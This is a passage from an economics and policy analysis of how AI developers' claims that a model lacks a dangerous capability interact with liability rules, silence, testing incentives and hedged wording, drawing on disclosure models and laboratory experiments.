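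### Did the developer look at all?

Whether a developer makes a claim or stays silent, outsiders may also not know if it ran a serious test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers hold back information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the company will earn. He answered that investors cannot be sure a manager has a forecast to release, so a manager who withholds a bad forecast can look the same as one who has no forecast.

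Suppose that 300 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability and that half of the developers have tested for it. To keep to Dye's assumptions, suppose also that tests are conclusive and that developers can prove the results. The 350 developers that tested and found their models safe disclose their results. The 150 that found the capability stay silent, as do the 500 that never tested. Of these 650 silent developers, 300 have dangerous models, so a reader should put the risk for each at 46%. With full unravelling, the reader would put it at 100% for each of the 150 developers that found the capability. Silence conceals less as testing becomes more common. If 90% of developers had tested, the estimate for a silent developer would rise to 81%.

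AI developers also have legitimate reasons for silence. Anthropic, for example, has said it may spend less time discussing a threshold when the safeguards are already in place. Each such reason makes it harder to tell when a developer is silent because of what it found.

Dye's managers have nothing to publish when they lack a forecast, so they stay silent. A developer that has barely tested its AI model can still truthfully announce that it found no evidence of danger, and the less it tests, the more likely it is to be able to say so. Unless readers can see the tests, they cannot tell this statement from one made after thorough testing.

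*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) considers what happens when investors learn bad news from another source. A manager who had kept quiet may then publish what he knows to show that things are less bad than investors fear, which reveals that he had the information all along. An AI developer could face the same situation after an outsider gets its model to complete half of an attack. If the company then publishes old test results in which the model failed at the other half, readers will worry less about the model, but they will also learn that the company had withheld those results.

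### A penalty in place of proof

The second half of Grossman's paper deals with qualities that a seller cannot prove. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but anyone can see when it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. A lawyer who cannot prove his skill can agree to take $10,000 if he wins and only $1,000 if he loses. Liability for falsely claiming that a model lacks a capability works in a similar way, because the developer stands to lose money if the capability comes to light.

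Let B be what a developer gains from a believed flat claim compared with saying nothing. Let L be the penalty if the claim proves false, and d the chance that a capability the model really has will surface and that someone will trace it to the claim. The remaining quantity is q, the chance that the model has the capability despite a null result. The expected penalty is then q × d × L. A developer that cares only about money makes the flat claim if

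B > q × d × L, or equivalently q < B / (d × L).

If the gain from a claim is 10, the penalty is 100 and the chance of discovery is 50%, the developer makes the claim only when q is below 10 / (0.5 × 100), or 20%. With the same 30% starting probability as before and a test sensitivity of 90%, q is 4.1% and the expected penalty is about 2, so the developer makes the claim. With a sensitivity of 50%, q is 17.6% and the expected penalty is 8.8, still slightly below the gain of 10, so the developer still makes the claim. With a sensitivity of 20%, q is 25.5% and the expected penalty is 12.8, so the developer stays silent. The developer makes the claim only if the test's sensitivity is above about 42%.

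Liability has partly restored unravelling, since the flat claim now carries information even though nobody has proved anything. Suppose there are 1,000 developers with each of these three tests, and readers cannot tell them apart. A reader who hears a flat claim knows it came from one of the two better groups. Their tests found nothing in 1,580 models, of which 180 have the capability, so the risk that a model has the capability after a flat claim is 11.4%. A developer that makes no flat claim either had a weak test or found the capability, and the risk for its model is 50.7%.

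Who speaks depends on the size of the gain relative to the penalty. The next table varies the gain and keeps the penalty and chance of discovery the same.

| Gain from the claim (B) | Who makes the flat claim | Risk after a claim | Risk after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.1 | Nobody | No claims | 30% |
| 2.1 to 8.8 | Null results at 90% sensitivity | 4.1% | 38.3% |
| 8.8 to 12.8 | Null results at 50% or 90% | 11.4% | 50.7% |
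| 12.8 to 50 | Every developer with a null result | 16.7% | 100% |
| Above 50 | Every developer, whatever it found | 30% | No silence |

When the gain exceeds d × L, which is 50 here, even a developer that has seen its model do the dangerous task makes the claim, so hearing it leaves readers at the 30% they started from. With gains between 12.8 and 50, developers that found the capability stay silent, but readers can no longer tell from a claim whether the test was good or poor. A law that punished only deliberate lies would have much the same effect. Developers with null results would face no penalty, however weak their tests, so a flat claim would mean only that the developer had found nothing.

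The chance of discovery, d, probably differs between developers in a way that widens the gap between their expected losses. Users may easily find a capability that a weak test missed, while one that survived a thorough search is probably harder to find. If d were 70% after the weakest test and 20% after the strongest, the expected losses would be 17.9 and 0.8, a much wider gap than before. Overconfidence works against this, because a developer decides on the basis of its own estimate of q. If it thinks its test has a sensitivity of 50% when the true figure is 20%, it will make the claim.

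This sorting of developers differs from Grossman's result for warranties. In his model every seller, good or bad, ends up offering a full warranty, because buyers take anything less as a sign of low quality. Buyers are fully compensated if the product fails, so quality doesn't matter to them, and the warranty doesn't reveal it. Full compensation cannot work for an AI model that helps someone spread a disease, because most victims would never have bought anything from the developer and no payment could make up for their loss. Liability for absence claims is closer to the signalling models of the economist Michael Spence, which Grossman contrasts with his own. In Spence's models, better firms offer larger warranties.

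### Penalties that are small, late or impossible to collect

Suppose the amounts in the example are in millions of dollars and a statute caps the penalty at $1 million. With a 50% chance of discovery, a developer can expect to lose at most $500,000, against a gain of $10 million. The formula gives a cutoff of 20. Since no probability can exceed 1, every developer makes the claim, including one that knows it is false. A product with sales of $1 billion a year takes in $500,000 in under four and a half hours, so even a very short delay in release could cost more than the expected penalty.

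A cap in one statute does not necessarily cap L, which includes everything the developer loses because it made the false claim: damages in other lawsuits, cancelled contracts, and lost customer trust. If those losses were $99 million, the cutoff would be 20% again. A small statutory penalty can also help indirectly if the investigation behind it makes the false claim more likely to be discovered or gives other claimants evidence.

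Once readers learn that everyone makes a worthless claim, they will stop believing it, and the part of B that comes from reassured customers will fall. But the part that comes from lighter safeguards and an earlier release does not depend on whether readers believe the claim, as long as nobody stops the developer.

Late discovery weakens the penalty in two ways. The first is discounting. If a developer discounts future money at 10% a year (dividing by 1.1 for each year of delay), a penalty of 100 in five years is equivalent to 62 today, and the cutoff rises from 20% to 32%. The developer with the weakest test now makes the claim too, as it would for any expected delay longer than about two and a half years. For a young company that discounts at 30% a year, that threshold is less than one year.

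Developers also lower d, the chance of discovery, when they replace their models quickly, because few people have a reason to go back to an old one. If d falls from 50% to below 39%, every developer with a null result speaks. Below 10%, those that found the capability speak too. The condition is therefore quite sensitive to whether anyone keeps looking for the capability after release.

A disaster may also cause more harm than the developer can pay for. Suppose that, on the scale of the example, a false claim leads to harm of 10,000 and the developer is worth 100. If it had to pay in full, its cutoff would be 0.2%, and only a test with a sensitivity above 99.5% would justify the claim. No developer could honestly say it had such a test, so none would make a flat claim. In fact the developer can lose only what it has, so its cutoff stays at 20%. Limited assets thus preserve some informative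 claims that full liability would deter, but the developer is then taking a risk largely at other people's expense. A start-up worth 15 would make the claim for a gain of 10 even if it had seen the capability, because its expected loss could not exceed 7.5.

L counts only the extra loss from having made the claim. If a large disaster would bankrupt the developer through liability for the harm itself, a false claim adds nothing to its losses. The penalty then deters false claims mainly when they can be exposed without anyone being hurt, such as by a researcher's demonstration, because the company still has money to lose. Outside testing therefore matters more than the size of the largest possible judgment.

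### How people read silence

All of these calculations assume that readers draw the right conclusions. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption for silence in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then chose an action. They also asked players about their beliefs to see whether senders who stayed silent expected receivers to draw the wrong conclusion.

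Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts, but the unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld, so withholding was a sensible response to receivers' lack of scepticism.

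In the example of the five certificates, moderate leniency is enough to stop the process early. Suppose half of the customers always assume that a silent developer is average, at 30%, while the other half reason correctly. If the developers at 40% and 50% both stay silent, the customers who reason correctly put them at 45%, and the average estimate across all customers is 37.5%. The developer at 40% would look worse if it disclosed its certificate, so it stays silent.

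Receivers fell short in this way when they had no repeated feedback, and readers of absence claims are in a similar position. They rarely find out whether a silent developer's model had the capability, and when they do, it may be years later. Regulators and insurers are probably more suspicious than players in a laboratory because suspicion is part of their job, but ordinary customers may not notice that a claim is missing.

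Liability also has less effect when readers barely penalise silence, because B measures the gain from making a claim compared with saying nothing. A developer with a reasonably good test then has less reason to risk a flat claim. If B fell from 10 to 5, the cutoff would drop to 10%, and the developer whose test has a sensitivity of 50% would stop making flat claims.

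## Does liability make developers test harder, or look less?

In the examples so far, each developer had a test of fixed quality and only had to decide what to say about the result. Real developers also decide how good the test will be. They can pay for more attempts and better tools, remove the model's refusals, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, or do none of these. Liability can encourage or discourage this work, depending on the rule. A developer has a reason to test well if it must pay whenever its claim turns out to be false, but if it must pay only when it knew the claim was false, it has a reason to avoid tests that could reveal the capability.

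### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Economists first studied this problem in markets for ordinary products. In 1985 Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite looked at sellers who could test their products for free, and found that a law requiring them to disclose the results could lead them not to test. Dranove and Jin's 2010 survey of such research, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, gives the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose everything it found.

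The earlier example of 1,000 developers, 300 of them with dangerous models, shows how this happens. Half of the 1,000 had run a conclusive test, and customers put the risk for each silent developer at 46%. Suppose one more developer is thinking of testing. It has a 70% chance of proving its model safe, which would bring customers' estimate down to 0, and a 30% chance of finding the capability, in which case it would say nothing and the estimate would stay at 46%. On average, customers will put its risk at about 14% if it tests and 46% if it doesn't.

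If developers also have a duty to disclose every result, a developer that finds the capability has to say so, and customers put its risk at 100%. Silent developers must not have tested, so customers put their risk at 30%. A developer that tests has a 70% chance of being rated 0% and a 30% chance of being rated 100%. That averages 30%, the same as without testing, so the developer no longer has any reason to test, even though the test is free.

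The duty to disclose made bad results more damaging to the firm and its ignorance less suspicious. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, prove that these two effects always lower the value of testing to a firm. In their model, a firm can pay to learn the harm h that its product causes. Under mandatory disclosure, knowing h is worth E(π(h)) − π(E(h)) to the firm, where π is its profit at a given level of known harm and E denotes an average. This value is above zero, unlike in the example, because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price. But it is less than the knowledge would be worth if the firm could keep bad results to itself.

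Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition for choosing between them. Firms test more under voluntary disclosure, so customers learn of more good results, but mandatory disclosure makes firms reveal the bad ones too. For dangerous AI capabilities, mandatory disclosure is probably better because the public most needs to know the bad results, but only if something else keeps developers testing.

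Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who may hide bad results investigate too much, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that his result assumes the seller knows no more than the buyer before investigating. They describe a woman who has lived in a house for ten years and suspects there is water under the foundations. She could hire a surveyor to find out, but under a duty to disclose she would have to show buyers the report. If she doesn't hire one, buyers will assume she is an average owner who never checked. The duty therefore leads the owners with the most reason to investigate to avoid doing so.

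An AI developer is in much the same position as this owner. It has watched the model in training and knows what its predecessor could do, so it usually has a better idea than its customers of what a harder test would find.

Raising the penalty for hiding bad news may not increase disclosure. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye found that sellers disclose less often as the damages for withholding information rise, or as sellers become more likely to be caught. This is plausibly because buyers who expect compensation for hidden defects worry less about a seller's silence.

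### Three rules and the same developer

Unlike a duty to disclose, liability for a false absence claim applies only to developers that choose to make one. Take the running example again, with a starting risk of 30%, a gain of 10, a penalty of 100 and a 50% chance of discovery, but suppose the developer now chooses its test before it knows the result. If the test finds the capability, the developer stays silent and gets 0. If the test finds nothing, the developer can claim that the capability is absent.

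If a test has 50% sensitivity, 85 of every 100 models get a null result, and 15 of those 85 have the capability. A developer that claims the capability is absent after every null result has an expected gain of 0.85 × 10 = 8.5. If courts punish every false claim that comes to light, the expected penalty is 0.15 × 0.5 × 100 = 7.5. The previous section's figure of 8.8 was the expected penalty given a null result. The next table repeats the calculation for the other tests, excluding the cost of testing.

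| Test sensitivity | Chance of a null result | Expected gain | Chance that the test misses the capability | Expected penalty | Gain minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 9.4 | 24% | 12.0 | −2.6 |
| 50% | 85% | 8.5 | 15% | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 73% | 7.3 | 3% | 1.5 | 5.8 |

Courts could apply three different liability rules to these numbers. Under a falsity rule, they punish any false claim. Under a knowledge rule, they punish a false claim only if the developer knew it was false. Under a reasonableness rule, they punish a false claim unless the developer tested well enough, which here means a sensitivity of at least 90%. A developer that would lose by making the claim stays silent and gets 0.

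| Rule | 20% sensitivity | 50% sensitivity | 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsity | 0 (silent) | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Knowledge | 9.4 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Reasonableness | 0 (silent) | 1.0 | 7.3 |

Under the falsity rule, the developer's payoff from claiming is 12s − 5, where s is the test's sensitivity, so each ten-percentage-point increase in sensitivity adds 1.2. The developer would pay up to 4.8 more for the 90% test than for the 50% test. But it can also stay silent. If the only good test costs more than 5.8, or if no test has a sensitivity above about 42%, the developer makes no claim, and liability gives it no reason to test.

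Under the knowledge rule, the developer's payoff is 10 − 3s, which is highest when it does no testing. A better test gives the developer no extra protection, since an honest mistake carries no penalty, and makes it more likely to learn something that rules out the claim. If all 1,000 developers chose the 20% test, 240 dangerous models would carry a flat claim, compared with 30 if they all chose the 90% test.

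The reasonableness rule gives developers the strongest incentive to use the 90% test, which has a payoff 6.3 higher than the 50% test. It gives them no incentive to go further, because a perfect test would lower the payoff from 7.3 to 7.0. Under the falsity rule, a perfect test would raise the payoff from 5.8 to 7.0.

These rules correspond roughly to familiar legal standards. Strict liability for false statements is a falsity rule, and a statute that requires proof of actual knowledge creates a knowledge rule. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, comes closest to a reasonableness rule. How close depends on whether a court requires reasonable testing, or only a reasonable reading of whatever tests the developer ran.

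That distinction also appears in the economics of accidents. Shavell showed in 1992 that strict liability leads firms to gather the right amount of information about the risks they create, according to *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014). Negligence may or may not do so, depending partly on whether courts judge only the precautions a firm took or also its decision to become informed.

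Bajtelsmit and Thistle then add insurance, and find that a firm can be better off not knowing its risk, even under strict liability. A risk-averse firm that doesn't know whether its activity is dangerous can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. If it finds out before buying, it may pay much less or much more. Their earlier work on negligence found that this incentive to stay ignorant disappears when insurers cannot tell which firms have investigated. An AI insurer that asks to see a developer's test results could therefore weaken the developer's incentive to run the tests.

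A duty to announce findings would also weaken the incentive to test under the falsity rule. With the 90% test, the developer finds the capability 27% of the time. If announcing it costs the developer more than about 21 compared with silence, the expected cost outweighs the 5.8 payoff from testing, and the developer does better not to test. With the 50% test, the threshold is about 7.

### Recklessness and wilful blindness

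People avoid inconvenient knowledge even without legal advice. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reviews experiments in which participants used uncertainty about the effects on others as an excuse to choose selfishly while still appearing fair. Two legal doctrines make this harder under a knowledge rule.

Recklessness means, roughly, going ahead despite a known serious risk. Suppose courts also punish a false claim if the developer knew there was at least a one-in-five chance of being wrong. After a null result from the 20% test, the chance that the model has the capability is still 25.5%, so the developer would face the full penalty for a false claim and stays silent. After a null result from the 50% test, the chance is 17.6%, so the developer can make the claim without risking that penalty. The payoffs from the weakest, middle and best tests become 0, 8.5 and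 7.3, so the developer now avoids the weakest test but still prefers the middle one to the best. Courts do not use a fixed percentage, but any such threshold has this effect, because a developer just below it gains nothing from testing further.

Recklessness also depends on what the developer believed. A company that has never measured how often its tests miss a capability can honestly say it thought the tests were reliable. It could learn more by planting a harmless ability in a model for its testers to find, but if they missed it, the company's next claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability would be riskier in court.

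Wilful blindness is a closer fit. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which proposes ways to measure what a company knows, describes wilful blindness as deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one already thinks highly probable. In *United States v. Jewell*, the court accepted suspicion and deliberate avoidance as a substitute for actual knowledge. In the paper's example, a firm suspects it is processing transactions for sanctioned parties and orders staff not to run a cheap, reliable check, and that order becomes evidence against the firm.

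The requirement that a fact be "highly probable" seriously limits the use of wilful blindness against absence claims. If a court took the phrase to mean more than half, a developer that starts out thinking there is a 30% chance the model has the capability could never be wilfully blind, however little it tested. One starting from 60% could be, because a null result from a test with 20% sensitivity leaves it at 54.5%. But a null result from a test with a sensitivity of one third would bring it down to 50%, which is no longer more than half. That test would give the developer a payoff of 8.0, compared with 7.0 for the 50% test and 4.6 for the 90% test, so the developer does just enough testing to fall outside the doctrine. The doctrine is most useful against a developer that skips an easy step, such as removing refusals or giving the model web search, after its own staff have warned that the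 step would probably change the result.

Product liability law also limits a developer's ability to plead ignorance. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the principle that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert, and the idea that a corporation knows what its employees collectively know. A developer could not then stay ignorant by keeping its biologists away from the people who write the system card. The paper would also treat developers as knowing the risks that their training data reflects. That seems too broad for claims that a model lacks a capability, because data from much of the public internet describes most known dangers, whether or not the model can use that information.

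### What developers write down

Proving that a developer knew its claim was false usually requires the developer's own records. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can sometimes discover what a firm knew because it can compel testimony under oath. Firms can anticipate this. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of an engineer whose email to a supervisor about a possible design fault may later implicate the company. It argues that without a duty to keep such records, companies will tend not to create them.

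There is some evidence of this in cyber insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers for limiting liability, and that companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. According to the paper, there is no reason AI would be different. But a company investigating a break-in already expects a lawsuit, while a developer testing a new model usually doesn't.

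Once the developer has made a claim, its position is closer to that company's. Suppose it made a flat claim after a null result from the 50% test, and further testing would raise the chance of exposure from 50% to 80%. Under the falsity rule, its expected penalty would rise from 8.8 to 14.1. Under the knowledge rule, it could become liable for a knowing falsehood if it found the capability and didn't withdraw the claim. Under either rule, liability that encouraged good testing before release can discourage it afterwards, unless developers that correct their own claims pay less. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal protection for those who disclose a risk before they have a remedy, because they may otherwise have strong reasons to conceal the risk.

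Under a reasonableness rule, a developer has to show how it tested, so good records can be its defence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues similarly for compulsory documentation that outsiders can examine, on the grounds that a company has a reason to handle a risk well once courts and the public can see what it did.

### Can a court tell a good test from a poor one?

Under the reasonableness rule, a court must judge a test's sensitivity, which even researchers who had planted a hidden ability themselves declined to estimate. In the running example, though, the developer still has an incentive to use the stronger test even if the court is often wrong. A developer with the 50% test has a payoff of 1.0 if the court always recognises that the test was too weak, and 8.5 if it never does. The developer prefers this test to the 90% one only if the court fails to recognise the weakness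 more than 84% of the time. Mistakes in the other direction matter even less. Wrongly rejecting one in five of the 90% tests lowers the developer's payoff by 0.3.

Test costs make the objection much more serious. If the 90% test costs 3 more than the 50% test, the court needs to be fooled only about 44% of the time. Developers would also learn what impresses judges. Hours spent and experts hired are easy to count, so a developer might buy more of both without improving the test. Courts would do better to ask whether the developer took specific steps that are known to matter and leave records, such as letting testers retrain the model.

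### Reasons to test that have nothing to do with court

The payoffs leave out other reasons a developer may want to know what its model can do, such as preventing a disaster, choosing the right safeguards, or selling the model to people who defend computer networks. Under the knowledge rule, a developer that discovers the capability loses the 10 it would have gained from a claim. If finding the capability is worth more than 10 to the developer, it will choose a better test even though the law gives it no reason to.

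Some developers do look for dangerous capabilities and publish what they find. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, and Anthropic published the crop-disease exercise that counted against its claim about biological weapons. A company trying to stay ignorant would have done neither. But these companies write their own safety frameworks and can change them, and a competitor with less to lose from a disaster may value the same discovery at less than 10.

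### When the required test gets old

A legislature or regulator could name the test that developers must run, so that courts would not have to judge how sensitive a test was. But the required test might miss some dangers, as tests required by existing product rules do. Polinsky and Shavell note that US bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and need not test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not the toxicity of the smoke.

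There is also an argument for having someone other than the developer set the standard for passing. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) find that when sellers choose their own tests, simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A higher standard for passing could give buyers better information and reduce the money wasted on testing.

A fixed standard is riskier for AI models than for mattresses because AI models change so fast. Suppose a required test has 90% sensitivity when regulators adopt it, but only 50% two years later, because newer models recognise it or because attackers use tools it omits. A developer that still runs the test has complied, so its payoff rises from 7.3 to 8.5. Among 1,000 developers with the same 30% starting risk, the number of dangerous models with a legally protected claim of safety rises from 30 to 150.

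## When does vague or unfalsifiable wording pay?

In the examples so far, a developer could only make a flat claim or stay silent. Real developers often write something in between, such as OpenAI's "we do not have definitive evidence". A hedged claim reassures readers less than a flat one, but the developer owes less if the model turns out to have the capability. How much liability encourages vague wording depends on how heavily readers discount a hedge and how much the hedge reduces what the developer owes.

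### The hedge as a third option

In the running example, a flat claim gains the developer 10 but carries a penalty of 100 if it proves false, and a hidden capability has a 50% chance of surfacing. If q is the chance that the model has the capability, the flat claim is worth 10 − 50q. A hedged claim that earns 80% of the gain and carries a penalty of only 10 is worth 8 − 5q. Silence is worth 0.

A developer does better with a flat claim than with a hedge when 10 − 50q is more than 8 − 5q, which means q is below 4.4%. A hedge always does better than silence, because 8 − 5q is positive even when q is 1. Without the option to hedge, developers make flat claims up to a q of 20% and say nothing above that. With it, every developer with a q above 4.4% hedges. Even a developer that is 95% sure its model has the capability expects to come out 3.25 ahead by hedging.

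If readers are warier and a hedge earns only 30% of the gain, the hedge is worth 3 − 5q. The flat claim beats the hedge when 45q is less than 7, so developers make flat claims when q is below 15.6%. The hedge beats silence when 5q is less than 3, so they hedge when q is between 15.6% and 60% and stay silent above that.

The next table applies both cases to the three tests from earlier sections.

| What the developer knows | q | Flat claim | Hedge at 80% | Hedge at 30% |
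|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null result, 90% sensitivity | 4.1% | 7.9 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Null result, 50% sensitivity | 17.6% | 1.2 | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| Null result, 20% sensitivity | 25.5% | −2.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Test found the capability | 100% | −40.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |

A developer in the last row can't truthfully write "we found no evidence". Under the table's assumptions, it can instead use looser words, such as "our results are not conclusive", that carry the same small penalty. If courts treated the looser words as a lie about the developer's own records, the penalty would be much larger and the developer would stay silent.

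With the generous 80%, only the developers with the best test make a flat claim. If 1,000 developers use each test, a reader who hears a hedge should put the risk at 38.3%, above the initial estimate of 30%. With the warier 30%, the reader learns much more. A flat claim implies a 4.1% risk, a hedge implies 21.8%, and silence means that the developer found the capability. A hedge is therefore useful when readers discount it properly, because it gives developers with middling evidence something accurate to say.

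That discount may not last. Once readers notice that only developers with null results hedge, they have reason to trust hedges more. If a hedge then brings developers more than half the gain of a flat claim, those that found the capability start hedging too, and the risk behind a hedge rises from 21.8% to 38.3%.

### What the hedge has to offer

The same comparison works for any numbers. Let h be the share of the gain B that a hedge keeps, and H the penalty it carries. As before, L is the penalty for a false flat claim and d is the chance of discovery. The developer prefers the flat claim to the hedge if

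q < (1 − h)B / (d(L − H))

and prefers the hedge to silence if q < hB / (dH). For anyone to hedge at all, h must be larger than H/L. In other words, the hedge has to keep a larger share of the gain than it keeps of the penalty.

| Share of gain kept | Penalty for the hedge | Flat claim | Hedge | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | Below 4.4% | Above 4.4% | Never |
| 30% | 10 | Below 15.6% | 15.6% to 60% | Above 60% |
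| 80% | 50 | Below 8% | 8% to 32% | Above 32% |
| 30% | 50 | Below 20% | Never | Above 20% |

In the last row, a hedged claim carries half the penalty of an unhedged one but brings less than a third of the gain, so nobody hedges. Whether courts would punish a hedged claim that heavily is a legal question for later.

Raising liability only for flat claims makes hedging more common. Suppose the penalty for a false flat claim doubles to 200 and a hedged claim still earns 80% as much as a flat one. Developers then make flat claims only when the chance of being wrong is below 2.1%, down from 4.4%. Even developers with the 90% test now hedge, so every developer uses the same wording and readers' estimate that a model has the capability returns to 30%. If a hedged claim earns only 30% as much, the cutoff is 7.4% and developers with the 90% test keep making flat claims.

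A cheap hedge also removes most of the reason to test well. A developer that always hedges expects 8 − 0.3 × 5 = 6.5, however much it tests. With the best test (90%), it can make a flat claim after a null result and hedge otherwise, which is worth 6.6, only about 0.1 more than not testing. When silence was the only alternative to a flat claim, a developer that paid for every false claim would pay up to 4.8 to move from the 50% test to the 90% one. With the hedge at 30%, the figure is 4.0.

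Readers' beliefs affect only part of h, because the gain from lighter safeguards and an earlier release doesn't depend on whether readers believe the claim. A hedge keeps all of that gain if it supports the same decision about the threshold. If that gain makes up more than half of B, a developer that has found the capability won't stay silent, however sceptical readers are. The hedge about GPT-5 didn't bring OpenAI this gain, because the company activated the High safeguards anyway.

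### What sceptical readers do to vague claims

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a speaker for whom bigger lies have bigger drawbacks, such as a penalty after someone checks the claim, the work of faking evidence, or a dislike of lying. The speaker has a type between 0 and 1 and wants listeners to think it is higher than it is. Almost everyone exaggerates, and listeners allow for it, so a speaker who told the truth would look worse than he is. Listeners can still work out a low type, because each low type makes a different exaggerated claim, but speakers near the top all make the highest possible claim.

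Higher lying costs let more types reveal themselves, but not all of them. In Kartik's main example, the range of types that can do so depends on the ratio of the cost of lying to the conflict of interest. When the two are equal, at most the lowest 37% of types can reveal themselves. When the cost of lying is ten times the conflict of interest, the limit rises to 90%.

Kartik then lets the speaker be vague, by saying that his type lies somewhere in a range. He suggests judging how far such a statement is a lie by its most favourable interpretation, so a range that includes the truth is penalised no more than the truth. Even so, there is an equilibrium in which vagueness gains the speaker nothing, because listeners treat any range as though it came from the lowest type in it. In that equilibrium, a developer that put the risk from its model "between 5% and 40%" would get the same reception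 as one that said 40%. This is the unravelling argument applied to vague statements instead of silence.

Vague wording helps a speaker when some listeners don't assume the worst about what it leaves open. Jeanne Hagenbach and Frédéric Koessler modelled such listeners in 2017, and Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann adapted the model for an experiment in *Spin Doctors* (2021). A sender has a type from 0 to 5 and wants the receiver to guess high. The sender can't lie, but can report any range that contains the true type, and does best by reporting a range from the true type up to 5. A sender of type 2 says "between 2 and 5". A sophisticated receiver guesses 2, while a naive one guesses 3.5, the middle of the range.

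Deception continues under a ban on ranges, because senders with low types stop reporting and naive receivers assume that a silent sender has the average type, 2.5. Sophisticated receivers do slightly worse under the ban, since silence could now come from several types. But in the model, receivers as a whole guess more accurately under the ban, whatever the share of naive ones.

### Vagueness as cover for a lie

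In the running example, a hedge replaces a flat claim that might be false. Drugov and Troya-Martinez (2018), in *Vague lies and lax standards of proof*, consider a seller who combines the two, biasing his advice to make the product sound better than it is and also making the advice noisier. An authority surveys a sample of buyers, compares what the advice led them to expect with what they got, and fines the seller if the average gap is too large to be due to chance.

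Noise protects the seller because it makes the gap harder to establish. With 100 buyers and the usual 5% significance level, the authority needs an average gap of about 1.6 to convict if individual errors have a standard deviation of 10, and about 3.3 if the standard deviation is 20. But the fine grows with the estimated gap, so a seller convicted despite the noise pays more. The seller does best with a moderate amount of noise, and adds more when he tells a bigger lie.

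Drugov and Troya-Martinez find that advice becomes both more biased and vaguer when the authority needs stronger proof to punish the seller, or when more buyers are credulous. Their authority punishes the false impression, however the seller created it, so stronger enforcement leaves him with less bias to hide. Harsher liability had the opposite effect in the running example, where it produced more hedging, because the heavy penalty there applies only to flat wording and developers can escape it by hedging.

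An authority can survey many buyers of a financial product, each of whom finds out how good it was, and estimate the average gap between what they expected and what they got. It would struggle to do this for a claim that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability. A claim that a model can't help design a pathogen, for example, has only one outcome, which may take years to appear, so there is no average gap to estimate. The authority could still ask a sample of readers what they took the claim to mean and compare their answers with the developer's test results.

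### Experiments with vague messages

Deversi and colleagues tested their predictions on 158 people in Munich in 2017. Half could send ranges, and the others could report only the exact type or nothing. Everyone played 15 rounds with changing partners. Senders earned more when receivers guessed high, and receivers earned more when they guessed accurately.

Most senders found the profitable strategy. Senders disclosed something 75% of the time when they could be vague, compared with 51.5% when they had to be exact. To compare receivers' guesses, the researchers rescaled every range to run from 0 to 1. A fully naive guess would be 0.5, and the senders' true types averaged 0.13. Receivers guessed 0.25 on average, so they made about two-thirds of the correction they should have made. Receivers differed, however, and the researchers classified 57% of them as sophisticated and the rest as naive.

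Exact language reduced the naive receivers' errors by about a quarter of a point on the 0-to-5 scale. Across all receivers, the effect was small and not statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers looked only at the 70% of interactions in which senders followed the theory. They argue that these senders are more like real firms, which have professionals to choose their words. That is plausible for AI developers, but the researchers chose this subset after the fact.

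Receivers also improved with practice. When senders could use ranges, receivers' average guess fell from 0.32 in the first five rounds to 0.19 in the last five, though it stayed too high throughout. But players saw the sender's true type after every round. Readers of claims about AI models rarely get such feedback, so the first five rounds are probably the better guide to how they would respond.

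Nobody could lie in that experiment, but Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, let people choose between lying and being vague. They recruited 96 students in Tilburg for 21 rounds of a game in which two players could each contribute to a joint project. Only one player, the leader, knew whether the project's value was low, intermediate or high. At the intermediate value, both players did better if both contributed than if neither did, but each did even better by letting the other contribute alone. The leader therefore had a reason to overstate the value of an intermediate project.

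In one version of the game, leaders had to name a single value for the project. Those with an intermediate project lied more than 70% of the time, and 63% of the time they said the value was high. In another version, leaders could also name several values or send a blank message. False claims of a high value fell to about 28%, and in 30% of cases leaders sent a blank message or said "intermediate or high". No law punished lying in the game, but people's own discomfort with it was enough to move many of them to vaguer wording.

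Leaders with a high-value project usually said exactly that, so a vague message suggested that the value was not high. When a leader contributed and said "intermediate or high", the value was high only 7% of the time, though this figure rests on few messages, most of them from two of the four groups of players. The other players did not pick up on this. After a leader contributed, they followed 87% of the time if the message was "high", 79% if it was blank and 71% if it was "intermediate or high", differences too small to be statistically significant with so few groups.

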